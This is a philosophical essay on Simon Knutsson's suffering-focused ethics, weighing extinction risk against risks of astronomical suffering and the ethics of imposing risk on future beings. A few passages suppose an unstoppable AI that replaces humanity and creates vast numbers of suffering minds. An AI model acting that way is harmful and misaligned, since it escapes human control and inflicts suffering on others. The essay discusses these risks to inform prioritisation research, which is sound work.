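# Simon Knutsson on extinction risk, risks of astronomical suffering, and priorities for AI

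## Knutsson's moral view and the two kinds of risk

Simon Knutsson is a Swedish philosopher who holds that reducing severe suffering comes first in ethics. He worked as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, and then did research at the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned partly with the risk of future suffering on an astronomical scale (Knutsson 2019). He left that group in 2019 and has pursued a doctorate in philosophy at Stockholm University. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page lists him as working part-time, writing and commenting on colleagues' texts.

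Many people who plan for the long-term future consider human extinction the most important outcome to prevent. Someone whose priority is preventing severe suffering has reason to doubt this. If humanity survives, the future might contain far more suffering than the past did, and money or time spent on preventing extinction can't be spent on preventing that suffering. Which risk deserves the effort depends on one's moral view and on how much the two risks overlap.

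### Three claims about suffering and value

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, above all severe suffering. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) describe a broad family in which views can be suffering-focused to different degrees. It includes negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise total suffering or ill-being, and "weak" versions that give happiness some weight of its own. Ragnar Ohlsson's 1979 Stockholm dissertation contains a suffering-focused prohibition on benefiting people with acceptable lives when doing so means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Karl Popper seems to have applied the priority on reducing suffering mainly to public policy.

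People who discuss such views often fail to distinguish three claims. The most basic is that severe suffering has priority over other moral concerns. Knutsson and Vinding base it partly on how such suffering feels and partly on the victim's standpoint. A person under torture may judge that nothing could ever make up for it, and Knutsson and Vinding think it right to respect that judgement. An animal cannot form this judgement, but it has not accepted its suffering either, and they consider this a serious moral problem too. They also reject hypothetical consent as a substitute, because a person who would have approved at a calmer time is, in their terms, a different "person-moment" from the one in agony. A critic can ask why the judgement made in agony should be authoritative. Extreme pain may leave a person unable to compare it fairly with anything else, much as comfort leaves other people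 unable to imagine the pain. Siding with the victim may still be decent, but it does not show that the victim's comparison is correct.

Knutsson also claims that creating happy beings is not morally important. A new happy life, considered apart from its effects on others, is a candidate for what he calls a pure benefit, meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad. Extra pleasure for someone already untroubled is another. Knutsson and Vinding ask the reader to compare relieving starvation with intensifying the pleasure of a person whose life has no problems. Only the first looks urgent. There is also no victim to complain if a happy person never comes into existence. In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) endorses the philosopher Clark Wolf's principle that when people are miserable, the right response is to improve their situation, and that creating happy people to counterbalance their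 misery is no substitute.

The step from "not urgent" to "not important" is open to dispute. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy lives can agree that an uncreated person has no complaint and still hold that a world with that person in it would have been better. Knutsson and Vinding doubt that creating purported goods matters at all, but they also argue that even if it did, preventing severe suffering would always come first.

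The most controversial claim is that nothing has positive value, meaning value that makes a world better than an empty one, which has no sentient beings. Knutsson doubts that such value exists, so he calls it "purported" positive value. Knutsson and Vinding propose that lives are either flawed or flawless, rather than falling on a scale from negative through neutral to positive, and that nothing can improve on flawlessness. They likewise see nothing that needs changing in empty space, where another person might see waste or unrealised potential. Knutsson concludes that an empty world is the best possible one.

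He accepts all three claims, but a person can accept some without the others. Holders of the weak views, for example, believe in positive value and still put severe suffering first. Knutsson and Vinding also imagine someone who denies that extra beings make things better but whose highest moral priority is preserving certain paintings. They add that their own suffering-focused views do not depend on denying positive value.

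Knutsson later drew a practical argument from the ethics of risk imposition, which concerns exposing someone to a chance of harm by one's own action. The argument, in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025), relies on something close to the claim about priority. It requires that extreme suffering weigh heavily enough that a benefit to other people does not justify risking it merely by being larger. It also requires that pure benefits justify less risk than the relief of serious harm does. Someone who thinks happy lives are valuable could accept both premises.

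### Why he is not simply a negative utilitarian

A strict negative utilitarian judges every act by whether any available alternative would leave a smaller total of ill-being. Knutsson rejects this test, mainly because he distrusts grand moral theories in general. In his experience, people accept a monstrous implication of their favourite theory because they think every theory has some odd implications. He replies that if all the theories are that bad, nobody has to pick one. Some people even come to see the monstrous act as desirable. Others stay passive about plain wrongs because their theory requires them to add up consequences that nobody can add up.

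He relies instead on narrower principles and a good deal of judgement. He thinks reducing extreme suffering tends to be very important, but does not automatically override everything else. If one plan would reduce slightly more suffering than another but requires manipulating people, the honest plan may be the right one. It may also be right to break a promise when doing so would prevent enough suffering.

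He also treats the question of how one should be as fundamental to morality. Knutsson asks the reader to imagine people who do nothing wrong but act out of selfishness, enjoy the thought of cruelty and would do serious harm given the chance. Such people seem morally flawed. A consequentialist can say that honesty and kindness matter because they usually produce good results. Knutsson thinks this makes their importance too accidental, since it is easy to describe realistic situations in which dishonesty or ruthlessness would produce the best results, and he does not think people should be dishonest or ruthless even then.

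Knutsson also counts more things as bad than a negative utilitarian does. He thinks gruesome violence, confinement, humiliation, ruined lives and life projects, and the ignoring of harm all make the world worse in themselves, although extreme suffering counts for much more. Critics often object that negative utilitarianism would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, if someone could. A view that counts violence as bad in itself, and gives weight to what sort of person would do such a thing, need not imply this, even if it ranks an empty world highest.

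The looseness of Knutsson's view has drawbacks. He says the view lacks implausible implications partly because it has no central principle from which to derive any, and a critic may answer that it has avoided the test rather than passed it. The view also gives the least guidance where the stakes are highest. Knutsson asks whether preventing the lifelong torture of a million beings would outweigh any amount of promise-keeping, and leaves the question open. His view gives a general direction to someone deciding how much ordinary good to give up for a small reduction in the chance of an astronomical disaster, but no way to work out the amount.

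### The objection from good experiences

A more immediate objection to the claim that the view has no implausible implications is that Knutsson denies that any experience is positive, while most people can name several that they think are. Cicero raised this objection against Epicurus and his followers, who held that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain has gone. He pointed to the pleasure of dining well. In a modern version by the philosopher Tim O'Keefe, someone who is already warm, full and hydrated eats a small piece of dark chocolate and greatly enjoys it. That person surely feels better than before, even though nothing was wrong.

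Knutsson (2022), in the draft *Undisturbedness as the Hedonic Ceiling*, defends the thesis that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. He points out that a counterexample needs both a completely undisturbed experience and a second experience that feels better, and he replies mainly that the first is very hard to find. He takes 52 kinds of unpleasant feeling from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism, adds dozens more (impatience, yearning, feeling like an impostor), and requires an undisturbed experience to be free of them all. Being warm and full is far from enough, because the person in O'Keefe's example may still be bored or restless or want something, and then the chocolate might feel good because it eases the boredom or the want.

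When Knutsson pays attention to his own experience, he always finds some disturbance, even if it is only the pressure of the floor against his feet. Of the philosophically trained people whose reports he gives, one always notices something, some others think they can but sound less sure, and one sometimes notices nothing, for instance in meditation. Knutsson suggests that disturbances can escape attention because they are diffuse, because people have grown used to them, or because expectations distort what people report.

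That last explanation can also be used against him. Someone who expects to find disturbance everywhere may classify a neutral pressure as unpleasant, and Knutsson allows that this could happen. Introspection is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute, and he claims only that his thesis is harder to refute than critics have supposed. This modest claim seems right. The thesis is also narrower than the denial of positive value, because it concerns only how experiences feel. Someone who thinks that knowledge or friendship is good in itself could accept it. Knutsson also concedes that he might underrate pleasures he has never had, such as those from various drugs.

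The denial affects ordinary life less than it first appears to. Knutsson and Vinding agree that excitement and gladness exist, and Knutsson thinks people should make one another happier, by which he means relieving ache, boredom, loneliness and the like. For people who are already alive, his advice would often match that of someone who believes in positive happiness. The two would disagree about whether to bring new people into existence, and much of the dispute about humanity's future depends on that question.

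### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity, or all sentient life, ceases to exist. Anyone concerned with suffering has to specify which they mean, because wild animals would go on suffering after humans died out. Existential risk includes human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

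An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Knutsson uses a definition from Tobias Baumann, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which requires that the suffering vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. A future with that much suffering can still contain a great many fortunate lives. Knutsson also thinks of an s-risk as an enormous number of personal disasters, each affecting one individual, such as serious illness, famine or bereavement.

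Knutsson notes that s-risks and existential risks overlap only in part. If people everywhere freely stopped having children and the last generation died peacefully in old age, humanity would go extinct without anything like an s-risk coming about.

In an expansionist future, humanity survives, settles space and fills it with new beings for the value their lives would have. If even a small share of those beings suffered severely, their total suffering could far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. An observer who thought the happy majority outweighed the rest might not consider this an existential catastrophe.

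Advanced AI could bring both disasters at once if it replaced humanity and went on creating artificial minds that suffer. Whether artificial minds can suffer is an open question. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* statement includes "potentially sentient artificial beings" among those whose suffering deserves consideration.

Knutsson and Vinding recommend working on s-risks to people with suffering-focused views on two conditions: the view must be sensitive to the scale of suffering, and s-risks must be the largest source of suffering in expectation, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The second condition is empirical, so no moral argument can establish it. They add that even someone who believes the second condition is met might do better to work on something else if s-risks turn out to be harder to influence.

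Researchers on s-risks have tried to identify factors that would make such outcomes more likely or more severe. Knutsson considers the capacity to create vast numbers of beings a basic risk factor. If the population were fixed, lives could be horrible and very long, but the total suffering would be limited compared with what a civilisation able to multiply its inhabitants could produce. He also lists large-scale space settlement, certain advanced technologies, malevolent actors and a lack of effort at prevention. In his view, perhaps the most prominent factor is conflict, especially an escalating war between global powers with potent technology. He tentatively adds some philosophical ideas, such as the belief that adding more and more happy lives is important even at the cost of more extreme suffering. He does not want to silence anyone who holds this belief, and he notes that a risk factor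 for one kind of disaster may still do more good than harm overall.

Most of the interventions Knutsson takes from this literature address the same factors. They include better governance of space, international cooperation, avoiding escalating conflicts and AI arms races, political measures to keep malevolent people out of power, and moral concern for all sentient beings. Another is to build safety mechanisms into AI systems specifically to prevent s-risks. He does not explain how such mechanisms would work or how governments might avoid an arms race. His published remarks on AI are brief and do not set out a strategy.

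## Why he doubts that human survival should be a priority

In the essay *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, written in 2016 and last revised in 2020, Knutsson concludes that people should not spend their efforts on ensuring that humanity survives. He thinks they should instead try to make the future less bad, in case it contains sentient life, and above all to avoid astronomical amounts of extreme suffering.

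He sets the past aside early on, because nobody can change it and a good future could still follow a terrible past. History so far may have been worse than nothing, and even the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose optimism Knutsson mainly argues against, was only "weakly inclined" to think otherwise. Present lives don't settle what future lives will be like either. Parfit pointed out that many pessimists took the nature of human life to be fixed, although discoveries such as anaesthetics had shown by the mid-nineteenth century that it could change radically. Knutsson accepts this and adds that future minds may be very different from present ones.

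### Three ways of ranking an empty future higher

The essay's strongest claim is that nothing can be better than an empty world. This amounts to denying that anything has positive value, so no forecast could count against it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige reached the claim by arguing that a person whose preferences are all satisfied adds nothing to the value of the world, while a single frustrated preference makes it slightly worse. In a 2024 essay on population ethics, Knutsson quotes Fehige's comparison with a barrel full to the rim. Removing a glass makes the barrel less full, but nobody can fill it any further. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, a theory on which experiences free of problems are already perfect, leads to the same conclusion only if nothing except experience matters for its own sake.

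People who believe in positive value may still think that no later good can counterbalance the torture and similar horrors that are almost certain to occur in the near future. Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher who died in 1982, held a similar view. He could not see how all the beauty in the world, or other people's happiness, could counterbalance the fate of a child slowly tormented to death. It is hard to deny that such horrors will occur, since nobody expects torture to stop within the next few years, so disagreement will be about whether later good can counterbalance them.

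This claim also does not, by itself, settle a decision about extinction risk. Suppose an event eighty years from now would end all sentient life, and someone can prevent it. The horrors of the next eighty years happen either way, so even if nothing can counterbalance them, they do not bear on whether the years after that would be worth having. Knutsson needs the further premise that similar horrors will continue. He believes they will, and in his 2023 statement of his moral view he calls every even remotely realistic future appalling. But that is a prediction about the very long run, and much less secure than a prediction about the next decade.

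The weakest claim is that perpetual emptiness has a higher expected value than a populated future. To assess it, one assigns each possible future a probability and a value, with an empty future at zero, then multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. This claim requires the weakest moral assumptions of the three but by far the strongest factual ones. Traditional utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, have to reject the two stronger claims but could accept this one if they expected the future to be bleak enough.

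A person can reject all three and still doubt that survival matters much. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a camp that ranks human extinction neither above nor below survival under certain conditions. Bergström (1978) expresses a related thought in *The consequences of pessimism*, a Swedish article that Knutsson has translated. Bergström saw no great difference between ten and a hundred completely happy generations before humanity's end, but a substantial difference between ten and a hundred unhappy ones.

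### Parfit's case for survival

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit suggested that there might be a way to avoid such calculations. He argued that people deciding what to do now need not know whether the future will be worth it, or even whether it is likely to be. It may be enough that the future could be worth it. If the near future will be worth having in itself, the present generation can leave later questions to its descendants. If the near future looks bleak, for example because of severe global overheating, the more distant future might still be good, and today's children might decide to bear the burden for its sake, as many people have before. Parents could justifiably have children and leave that choice to them. Parfit concluded that what now matters most is to avoid ending human history.

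The argument is attractive because a surviving humanity can still choose to die out by having no more children, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But it depends heavily on the claim that the future "might" be very good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive, and points out that saying the future might be very good is far from saying that it will be.

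Knutsson objects to the picture of children nobly accepting their burdens. Many will die young, in terrible ways, before they have any idea whether they would have preferred not to exist. Some adults will suffer so badly that they wish they had never been born, and would not agree to suffer for the sake of the future. Parfit presumably knew this, so Knutsson infers that the real premise is that survival is important enough to make extreme suffering acceptable, whether or not its victims would have approved. The objection does not refute that premise, but it counters the impression that the people who suffer for a good future will have volunteered. Knutsson later took up the question of whether anyone may impose such suffering on others.

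He also thinks that people with a minority moral view have little reason to trust their descendants with the decision. His example is antinatalists, who think it wrong to have children. They tend to leave no descendants, so evolution selects against whatever disposes people to hold the view. Parfit probably hoped that later generations would decide better because they would know more, and it is ordinarily some evidence against a view if better-informed people reject it. Antinatalism is an exception because it can become less common for reasons unrelated to its merits. The exception less clearly covers suffering-focused views in general, since a person can give priority to reducing suffering and still have a large family.

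His main objection is that the longer humanity continues, the more chances people have to bring about, by accident or on purpose, a future much worse than an empty world. Parfit does not mention this risk. Knutsson's examples of how it could happen include a new social movement, a tyrannical world government, competitive pressures and an unstoppable artificial intelligence that sets about creating a horrible future. He does not explain how such an AI might arise or what it would do. The risk would remain even if everyone in the next few generations lived a wonderful life, so a good near future cannot by itself justify carrying on. This criticism of Parfit seems right, because leaving a decision to one's descendants is useful only if they keep the power to make it, and a tyranny or an unstoppable AI could take that power away.

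More time brings more chances of a very good outcome as well as a very bad one, so the risk of astronomical suffering does not by itself make the expected value of the future negative. Knutsson takes the risk to support his view that the expected value is negative, but he gives no probabilities and does not compare how bad the worst futures would be with how good the best would be. If a good future had a 99 per cent chance and a disastrous one had a 1 per cent chance, the disaster would have to be more than 99 times as bad as the good future was good for the expected value to be negative. Someone who gives torture far more weight than pleasure may well think it would be, while someone who weighs them equally may not. People who deny positive value do not need this calculation, because they think no future contains any good that could offset the bad. The objection is therefore least decisive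 for readers who do have to weigh good futures against bad ones.

Wilkinson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the available evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution on which the expected sum of value in humanity's future is undefined. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which has no average because its extreme outcomes are so likely. The expected value would then be neither positive nor negative.

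Knutsson's practical advice might not depend on whether the future will be good. Someone who thinks it probably will be can still believe that an hour spent improving the future does more good than an hour spent ensuring that humanity survives. That depends on how much people can influence each, and on how much others are already doing, which Knutsson does not discuss in the essay.

### Bad acts and traits in an expansionist future

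Parfit and the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö both wrote hopefully about new kinds of beings spreading through space. Tännsjö pictured a starry sky in which every twinkling light is a blissful robot. In a draft that he revised substantially the following year, Knutsson (2022) asks what such beings would be like and what it would take to bring about such a future. He argues that six kinds of acts and traits are bad in themselves: harming others, exposing them to risks of harm, enabling suffering for the sake of purported goods, ignoring harms for the same purpose, holding certain optimistic views about value (such as that other people's bliss can outweigh one person's extreme misery), and not being pained by others' misery.

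He argues partly from what such acts express, such as neglect or a lack of compassion, and partly by extending clear cases. It seems worse to be a monstrously cruel person, apart from what happens to the victims. Ordinary violence seems bad in the same way, and Knutsson finds no point at which the badness stops as the harm becomes milder or less direct. The badness doesn't seem to depend on understanding the harm either, since he thinks it is worse to be a human who wounds others with no idea that it hurts them than to be one who harms nobody. If that is right, he sees no reason to exempt other animals, or artificial beings that have welfare. He claims only that it is worse to be a creature that harms others, not that the creature is to blame, since a predator may have to kill to live.

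Knutsson argues that expansionist futures would contain a good deal of this badness, beginning with the people who bring them about. They would need power and money, which people often acquire and use harmfully. They would also expose vast numbers of beings to possible harm by creating them. And people intent on filling space with happy lives are presumably not much troubled by existing misery, or they would be working on that instead.

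Even the finished paradise might have these faults. Its inhabitants might be willing to harm others to preserve it, and further expansion could bring them into conflict with other civilisations. Suffering may well exist elsewhere in the universe. If that possibility does not pain the blissful robots, Knutsson thinks they have a bad trait, like someone who feels nothing on learning that a close relative is in agony in an emergency room. If it does pain them, their lives are worse for it.

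Much of this will convince only readers who are already sympathetic. If great happiness can outweigh misery, a person who believes so is not obviously callous, and Knutsson comes close to assuming what is in dispute when he counts the belief itself as bad. He acknowledges that his predictions are speculative. He also claims less than the draft's pessimistic tone might suggest. His claim is that the future will plausibly be worse than it looks to someone who ignores acts and traits, and such a future could still be good.

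The philosopher Krister Bykvist, who commented on the draft, objected that bad acts and traits have good counterparts, so if cruelty counts against the future, kindness should count in its favour. Knutsson's main reply is that there is an ideal way to act and be, which a being can fall short of but not exceed. He cites a comparison between virtue and health, on which gratitude is freedom from the defect of ingratitude. He also replies that even if kindness had positive value, no amount of it could counterbalance the most monstrous things that people do. These replies apply the two strongest claims of the empty-world essay to character, but they give a reader who rejected those claims little new reason to accept them. For that reader, the draft adds what future beings are like to a calculation of how they feel, but kindness must then be counted as well as cruelty.

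### Crisp's more modest pessimism

In *Pessimism about the future*, Crisp (2022) imagines a huge asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think the collision would be bad overall, and pessimists think it would be good. Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, which is easier to support than pessimism itself.

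Like Hedenius, Crisp relies on the idea that some suffering is too bad for any good to counterbalance, but he looks for the smallest amount that might plausibly qualify. He settles on an hour of severe torture by electric shock, including the terror, humiliation and despair. It seems to him as reasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure could make up for such an hour as to hold that some amount could.

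A standard objection starts with a series of painful hours, from a hangnail up to the torture, each only slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a slightly higher voltage would have to turn a pain that pleasure can outweigh into one that it cannot. Crisp answers that people can tell a bald head from a hairy one without knowing which hair makes the difference. The comparison is limited, because nothing of enormous importance depends on whether a head is bald. Another objection divides the hour into 3,600 seconds scattered across a very long and otherwise happy life. Choosing immediate death over that life looks like a clear mistake. Crisp replies that anyone who accepts his judgement about the hour should regard the scattered seconds as equally bad in total. He adds that imagining a single second gives a poor idea of what it is like to dread the next few minutes of agony.

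Most people who make these judgements have never experienced severe torture, and those who have may be unable to remember how bad it was. Crisp thinks such difficulties help to show that pessimism is reasonable, though they would seem to support agnosticism at least as well. He also grants that there may be good arguments that some experience could be so good that it outweighs any amount of badness, and that optimism based on this idea should count as no less reasonable than pessimism. Knutsson would not grant that, since he thinks the pessimistic answer is correct. Crisp gives people a reason to stop treating optimism as the default, but he does not tell a donor which of several equally reasonable views to act on.

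### Whether the view recommends causing extinction

Hedenius concluded from his own premises that if an empty world is the best one, someone ought to bring it about. He called this conclusion insane but never found a way out that fully convinced him. Bergström answered that the conclusion does not follow, because someone who judges history as a whole to be bad can still expect the rest of it to be good. Even if the future is going to be bad, he argued, people may be able to make it good, and then they should do that instead. When Knutsson interviewed him in 2019 and asked whether any individual could do this, Bergström agreed that it would take many people and that Hedenius should have said so in reply. Bergström's answer therefore gives little help to a lone consequentialist who has to choose among the acts available.

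Knutsson avoids the problem because he does not decide which actions are right by ranking outcomes alone. In the empty-world essay, he considers it fine to argue that humans ought to stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources on its own survival, but he adds that nobody should advocate or engage in violence.

This leaves harder cases between killing people and declining to fund their protection. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that the only person able to deflect the asteroid should let it hit. A ban on violence does not obviously cover that case. In his 2024 essay, Knutsson still lists this as a research question: which acts are permissible when they affect the risk of astronomical suffering or the prospect of a population of zero?

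The world destruction argument is the objection that negative utilitarianism would justify killing everyone painlessly. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that a parallel objection applies to traditional utilitarianism. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a suffering-free paradise and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarians can answer that such an opportunity is unlikely to arise, or that people do most good if they are firmly disposed not to kill, but negative utilitarians can give the same answers. Knutsson finds the replacement case harder to accept, because killing to prevent something worse is generally less objectionable than killing to create more happiness.

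If he is right, this objection is no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism, but that does not make negative utilitarianism acceptable. A reader may conclude that both theories are false, and someone who thinks mass killing is wrong whatever its consequences does not have to choose between them. The parallel also does not support the claim that an empty world is best, or affect how much anyone should spend on preventing extinction.

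Human extinction might not produce an empty world. Wild animals would remain, without the humans who might one day have helped them, and another spacefaring civilisation might eventually evolve. But humans could no longer spread suffering beyond Earth. Knutsson raises these points in the same paper without reaching an overall verdict. He considers artificial intelligence one of the most feasible causes of human extinction, and he notes that an AI that replaced humanity might expand into space for resources and create far more sentient beings than had existed before. For someone whose priority is to reduce suffering, that could be much worse than human survival.

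## The argument from the ethics of imposing risk

Knutsson (2025) asks what risks people may impose on others to secure a long and happy future. This later argument does not require anyone to decide whether the future will be better or worse than an empty world. It appears in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* in March 2025.

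A basic idea in the ethics of risk, which he takes from the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe, is that creating a risk has a moral cost even if nobody gets hurt. Someone who carelessly stores explosives in a block of flats does wrong even if they never go off. Knutsson does not number the steps of his own argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Exposing someone to a risk of harm needs a justification. If the possible harm is extreme suffering and the person has not consented, it is not enough that other people would gain more.
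2. A risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is extreme, when the people at risk have no say and have not consented, when someone else stands to benefit, and when the benefit is a pure one.
3. Efforts to secure a vast future full of happy beings expose future beings to a risk with all these features.
4. People should therefore generally limit such efforts, and efforts to prevent extinction, to measures that also reduce personal disasters and s-risks, or at least do not increase them.

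Knutsson supports the point about pure benefits with two examples of driving. In the first, a driver hurries a badly injured person to hospital, where prompt treatment has a good chance of preventing chronic pain. Hurrying puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but it seems right. In the second, the driver imposes the same risk on pedestrians only to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Knutsson finds this unjustifiable, or at least harder to justify than the drive to the hospital, and his second premise requires only the weaker judgement.

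The point about consent also has support outside Knutsson's work. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) discuss a lead hiker who must decide whether to climb on in bad weather or turn back, but cannot consult the companions on the same rope. Most people think the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that this judgement is explained well by a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who have not consented, although they do not claim that such a duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it.

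### Why the victims would not be the beneficiaries

Knutsson imagines an old hermit with no family who swims for exercise and enjoyment although he might drown. The hermit seems to do little wrong, since he decides for himself and both the risk and the benefit are his. Settling space to fill it with happy beings is different, because people alive now would make the decision, while most of those who might suffer do not exist yet and cannot consent.

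Knutsson argues that there is unlikely to be any future person who faces a small chance of torment and a large chance of happiness, so the risk cannot be defended as a gamble in that person's interest. A flourishing civilisation and a civilisation full of torture are alternative histories, and they would contain different individuals. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that a traffic delay can change when a couple conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. That child then affects the timing of other conceptions, and the differences spread. After enough time, two very different histories would probably have nobody in common.

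The victims of the bad future would therefore never have had a chance at the happiness that was supposed to justify the risk, because that happiness would have belonged to other people. Knutsson adds that some people who promote a grand cosmic future may do so partly because it gives them hope or a sense of purpose. He considers it a further fault that they would then benefit from a risk that others bear.

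Even if all this is right, the conclusion goes further than the premises support. The premises imply that imposing a risk is hard to justify, but the conclusion rules out almost any increase in s-risks. Knutsson partly addresses this by arguing that the limit would sacrifice little, because measures such as preventing the worst global conflicts and improving political institutions help both to prevent extinction and to reduce s-risks. If so, there is seldom a good reason to choose a measure that makes s-risks more likely. But if some effective ways of preventing extinction do make s-risks slightly more likely, the premises alone do not show that using them would be wrong.

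### What would be bad about extinction

Knutsson separates the concerns people may have about extinction. He counts the deaths and suffering of existing individuals as personal disasters, as he would in any other catastrophe. The death of the last member of a species is one such disaster, while the deaths of billions of people are billions of them. He does not think that extinction adds a separate moral concern, but he says that the difference between ten million deaths and ten billion matters. With a population of eight billion, lowering the chance of sudden extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation. His view therefore gives people a very strong reason to prevent involuntary extinction.

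He mentions some considerations on the other side. Other measures might prevent more deaths for the same money, and nobody would be left to mourn after extinction. He also notes that so many animals die on Earth in normal times that a sudden mass death might not be very different in numbers. This last comparison is weak, since it would make almost any human catastrophe look small.

Extinction would also mean that no new happy lives come into existence. Knutsson sees nothing bad in this, but he argues that even someone who regrets this should not try to bring about happy lives by exposing others to extreme suffering.

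The remaining concern is the loss of something, such as a species, a culture or human knowledge, that is valuable in itself and not only because it is good for individuals. Knutsson doubts that such impersonal value exists and compares it with national glory. Most people now think it wrong to accept misery and death among innocent people for the glory of a nation, and he asks why the glory of a whole civilisation should be different. He also asks why the human species should matter more than the many species of plants and insects that die out. If the answer is intelligence, more intelligent humans would seem to matter more than other humans. A defender of impersonal value could say that civilisation matters for its history or achievements and still agree that its survival would not justify torture.

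### How strict the limit is

An illustration with invented figures, which are not Knutsson's, shows what the limit requires. Suppose that a measure would lower the risk of human extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, that 2 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives contain an s-risk, and that no s-risk can come about unless humanity survives. The total probability of an s-risk before and after the measure is:

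- before: 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.80 per cent
- after: 0.91 × 0.02 = 1.82 per cent

The measure makes survival more likely and changes nothing else, so it raises the s-risk and fails the test. To pass, it would also have to lower the share of surviving futures that contain an s-risk from 2 per cent to about 1.98 per cent (1.80 divided by 0.91). A treaty that made a world war less likely might well achieve this small improvement, but a telescope that spots asteroids probably would not.

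The asteroid case is awkward for Knutsson. With eight billion people alive, the telescope would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, and preventing deaths is not a pure benefit. The telescope is much more like the drive to the hospital, where he accepts a slightly higher risk to pedestrians. He could answer that an s-risk is so much worse than the deaths of everyone alive that adding even 0.02 percentage points of risk is too much. That may be true, but it depends on how bad and how likely the s-risk is, and his points about consent and pure benefits do not establish either.

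Knutsson states the limit more strictly in his conclusion than in his abstract. In the conclusion, he says that measures to prevent extinction should not increase personal disasters either. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every measure that works, because each additional generation will have its own illnesses and bereavements. In the abstract, he says only that measures should "generally" not increase the risk of severe ill-being on a large scale. The argument is more plausible with "generally", which allows exceptions.

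The calculation also changes if s-risks can occur without humans. Another civilisation might cause one that surviving humans would have stopped, or an AI that outlived humanity could cause one. In the example, the measure would lower the total s-risk if more than 2 per cent of futures without humans contained an s-risk. In a note, Knutsson accepts that someone might keep life on Earth going to reduce s-risks elsewhere, but he replies that creating new beings is central to preventing extinction and filling the future with value, not to reducing s-risks. This explains why work on s-risks usually avoids the problem, but it does not show that the universe would be safer without humans.

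Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, reaches a more drastic result in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). He argues that utilitarians who give extra weight to the worst outcomes may have to favour hastening extinction, because survival makes a long, miserable future more likely. He remains agnostic about whether to accept this result or reject the utilitarian assumptions behind it. Knutsson's argument concerns who bears a risk, who consents and who benefits. It limits how people may prevent extinction but does not recommend that anyone hasten it.

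Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that even someone whose first priority is avoiding a miserable future could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. In the example above, that would mean lowering the 2 per cent instead of raising the 10 per cent. They also doubt that anyone could cause extinction peacefully, and building weapons to do so could itself make a miserable future more likely.

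### Whether keeping humanity alive imposes a risk

The third premise assumes that people who help humanity survive expose future beings to risk. One difficulty is that the victims would otherwise not exist. A person tortured in the year 3000 would not have been better off if humanity had died out, so on a comparative account of harm, survival has not harmed that person. *Against Anti-natalism* gives a good reason to reject this account in such cases: being brought into a life of pure misery is plainly bad for someone, even though that person has no better alternative. By the same reasoning, the essay treats a very good life as a benefit to the person who gets it. Knutsson's second premise allows for such benefits.

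Deflecting an asteroid is also only remotely connected to a crime that someone else commits centuries later. Knutsson writes that by continuing to exist and have children, people "enable" the suffering of later generations, and he treats enabling as a way of exposing them to risk. People can sometimes be responsible for harm that others choose to inflict. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing how the dictator will use them, and they think the trader is involved in the harm. But the engineer who deflects the asteroid, unlike the trader, does not supply the means for a crime he foresees.

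MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that counting remote effects as harms one does can lead to an absurd conclusion. Driving to the supermarket changes who is born, and some of those people will eventually cause fatal accidents, while others will save lives. If doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, and harms weigh more than benefits of the same size, the lives saved may not make up for the deaths caused. In that case, nobody should drive to the supermarket, or do much else. They present this as a problem for moral theories that distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

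Knutsson can avoid this result by denying that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But then failing to prevent extinction may be as serious as causing it, and that failure exposes people alive now to death, most of whom have not consented. If he accepts that doing harm is worse, he has to explain why his argument does not condemn ordinary errands. He could say that s-risks are a recognisable danger of particular projects, such as settling space, whereas the effects of a shopping trip are as likely to be good as bad. That distinction seems reasonable, though it fits large projects better than the mere survival of humanity.

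Knutsson suggests that some omissions may count less than actions, but he takes no firm position on omissions and does not use this as a premise. An aircraft inspector who skips critical checks clearly puts passengers at risk. An adult who decides not to have a child, however, does not seem to impose on others all the risks that the child would have reduced. In the case of extinction, a negligent official in charge of pandemic defences would resemble the inspector, while a private donor who chooses a different cause seems closer to the childless adult.

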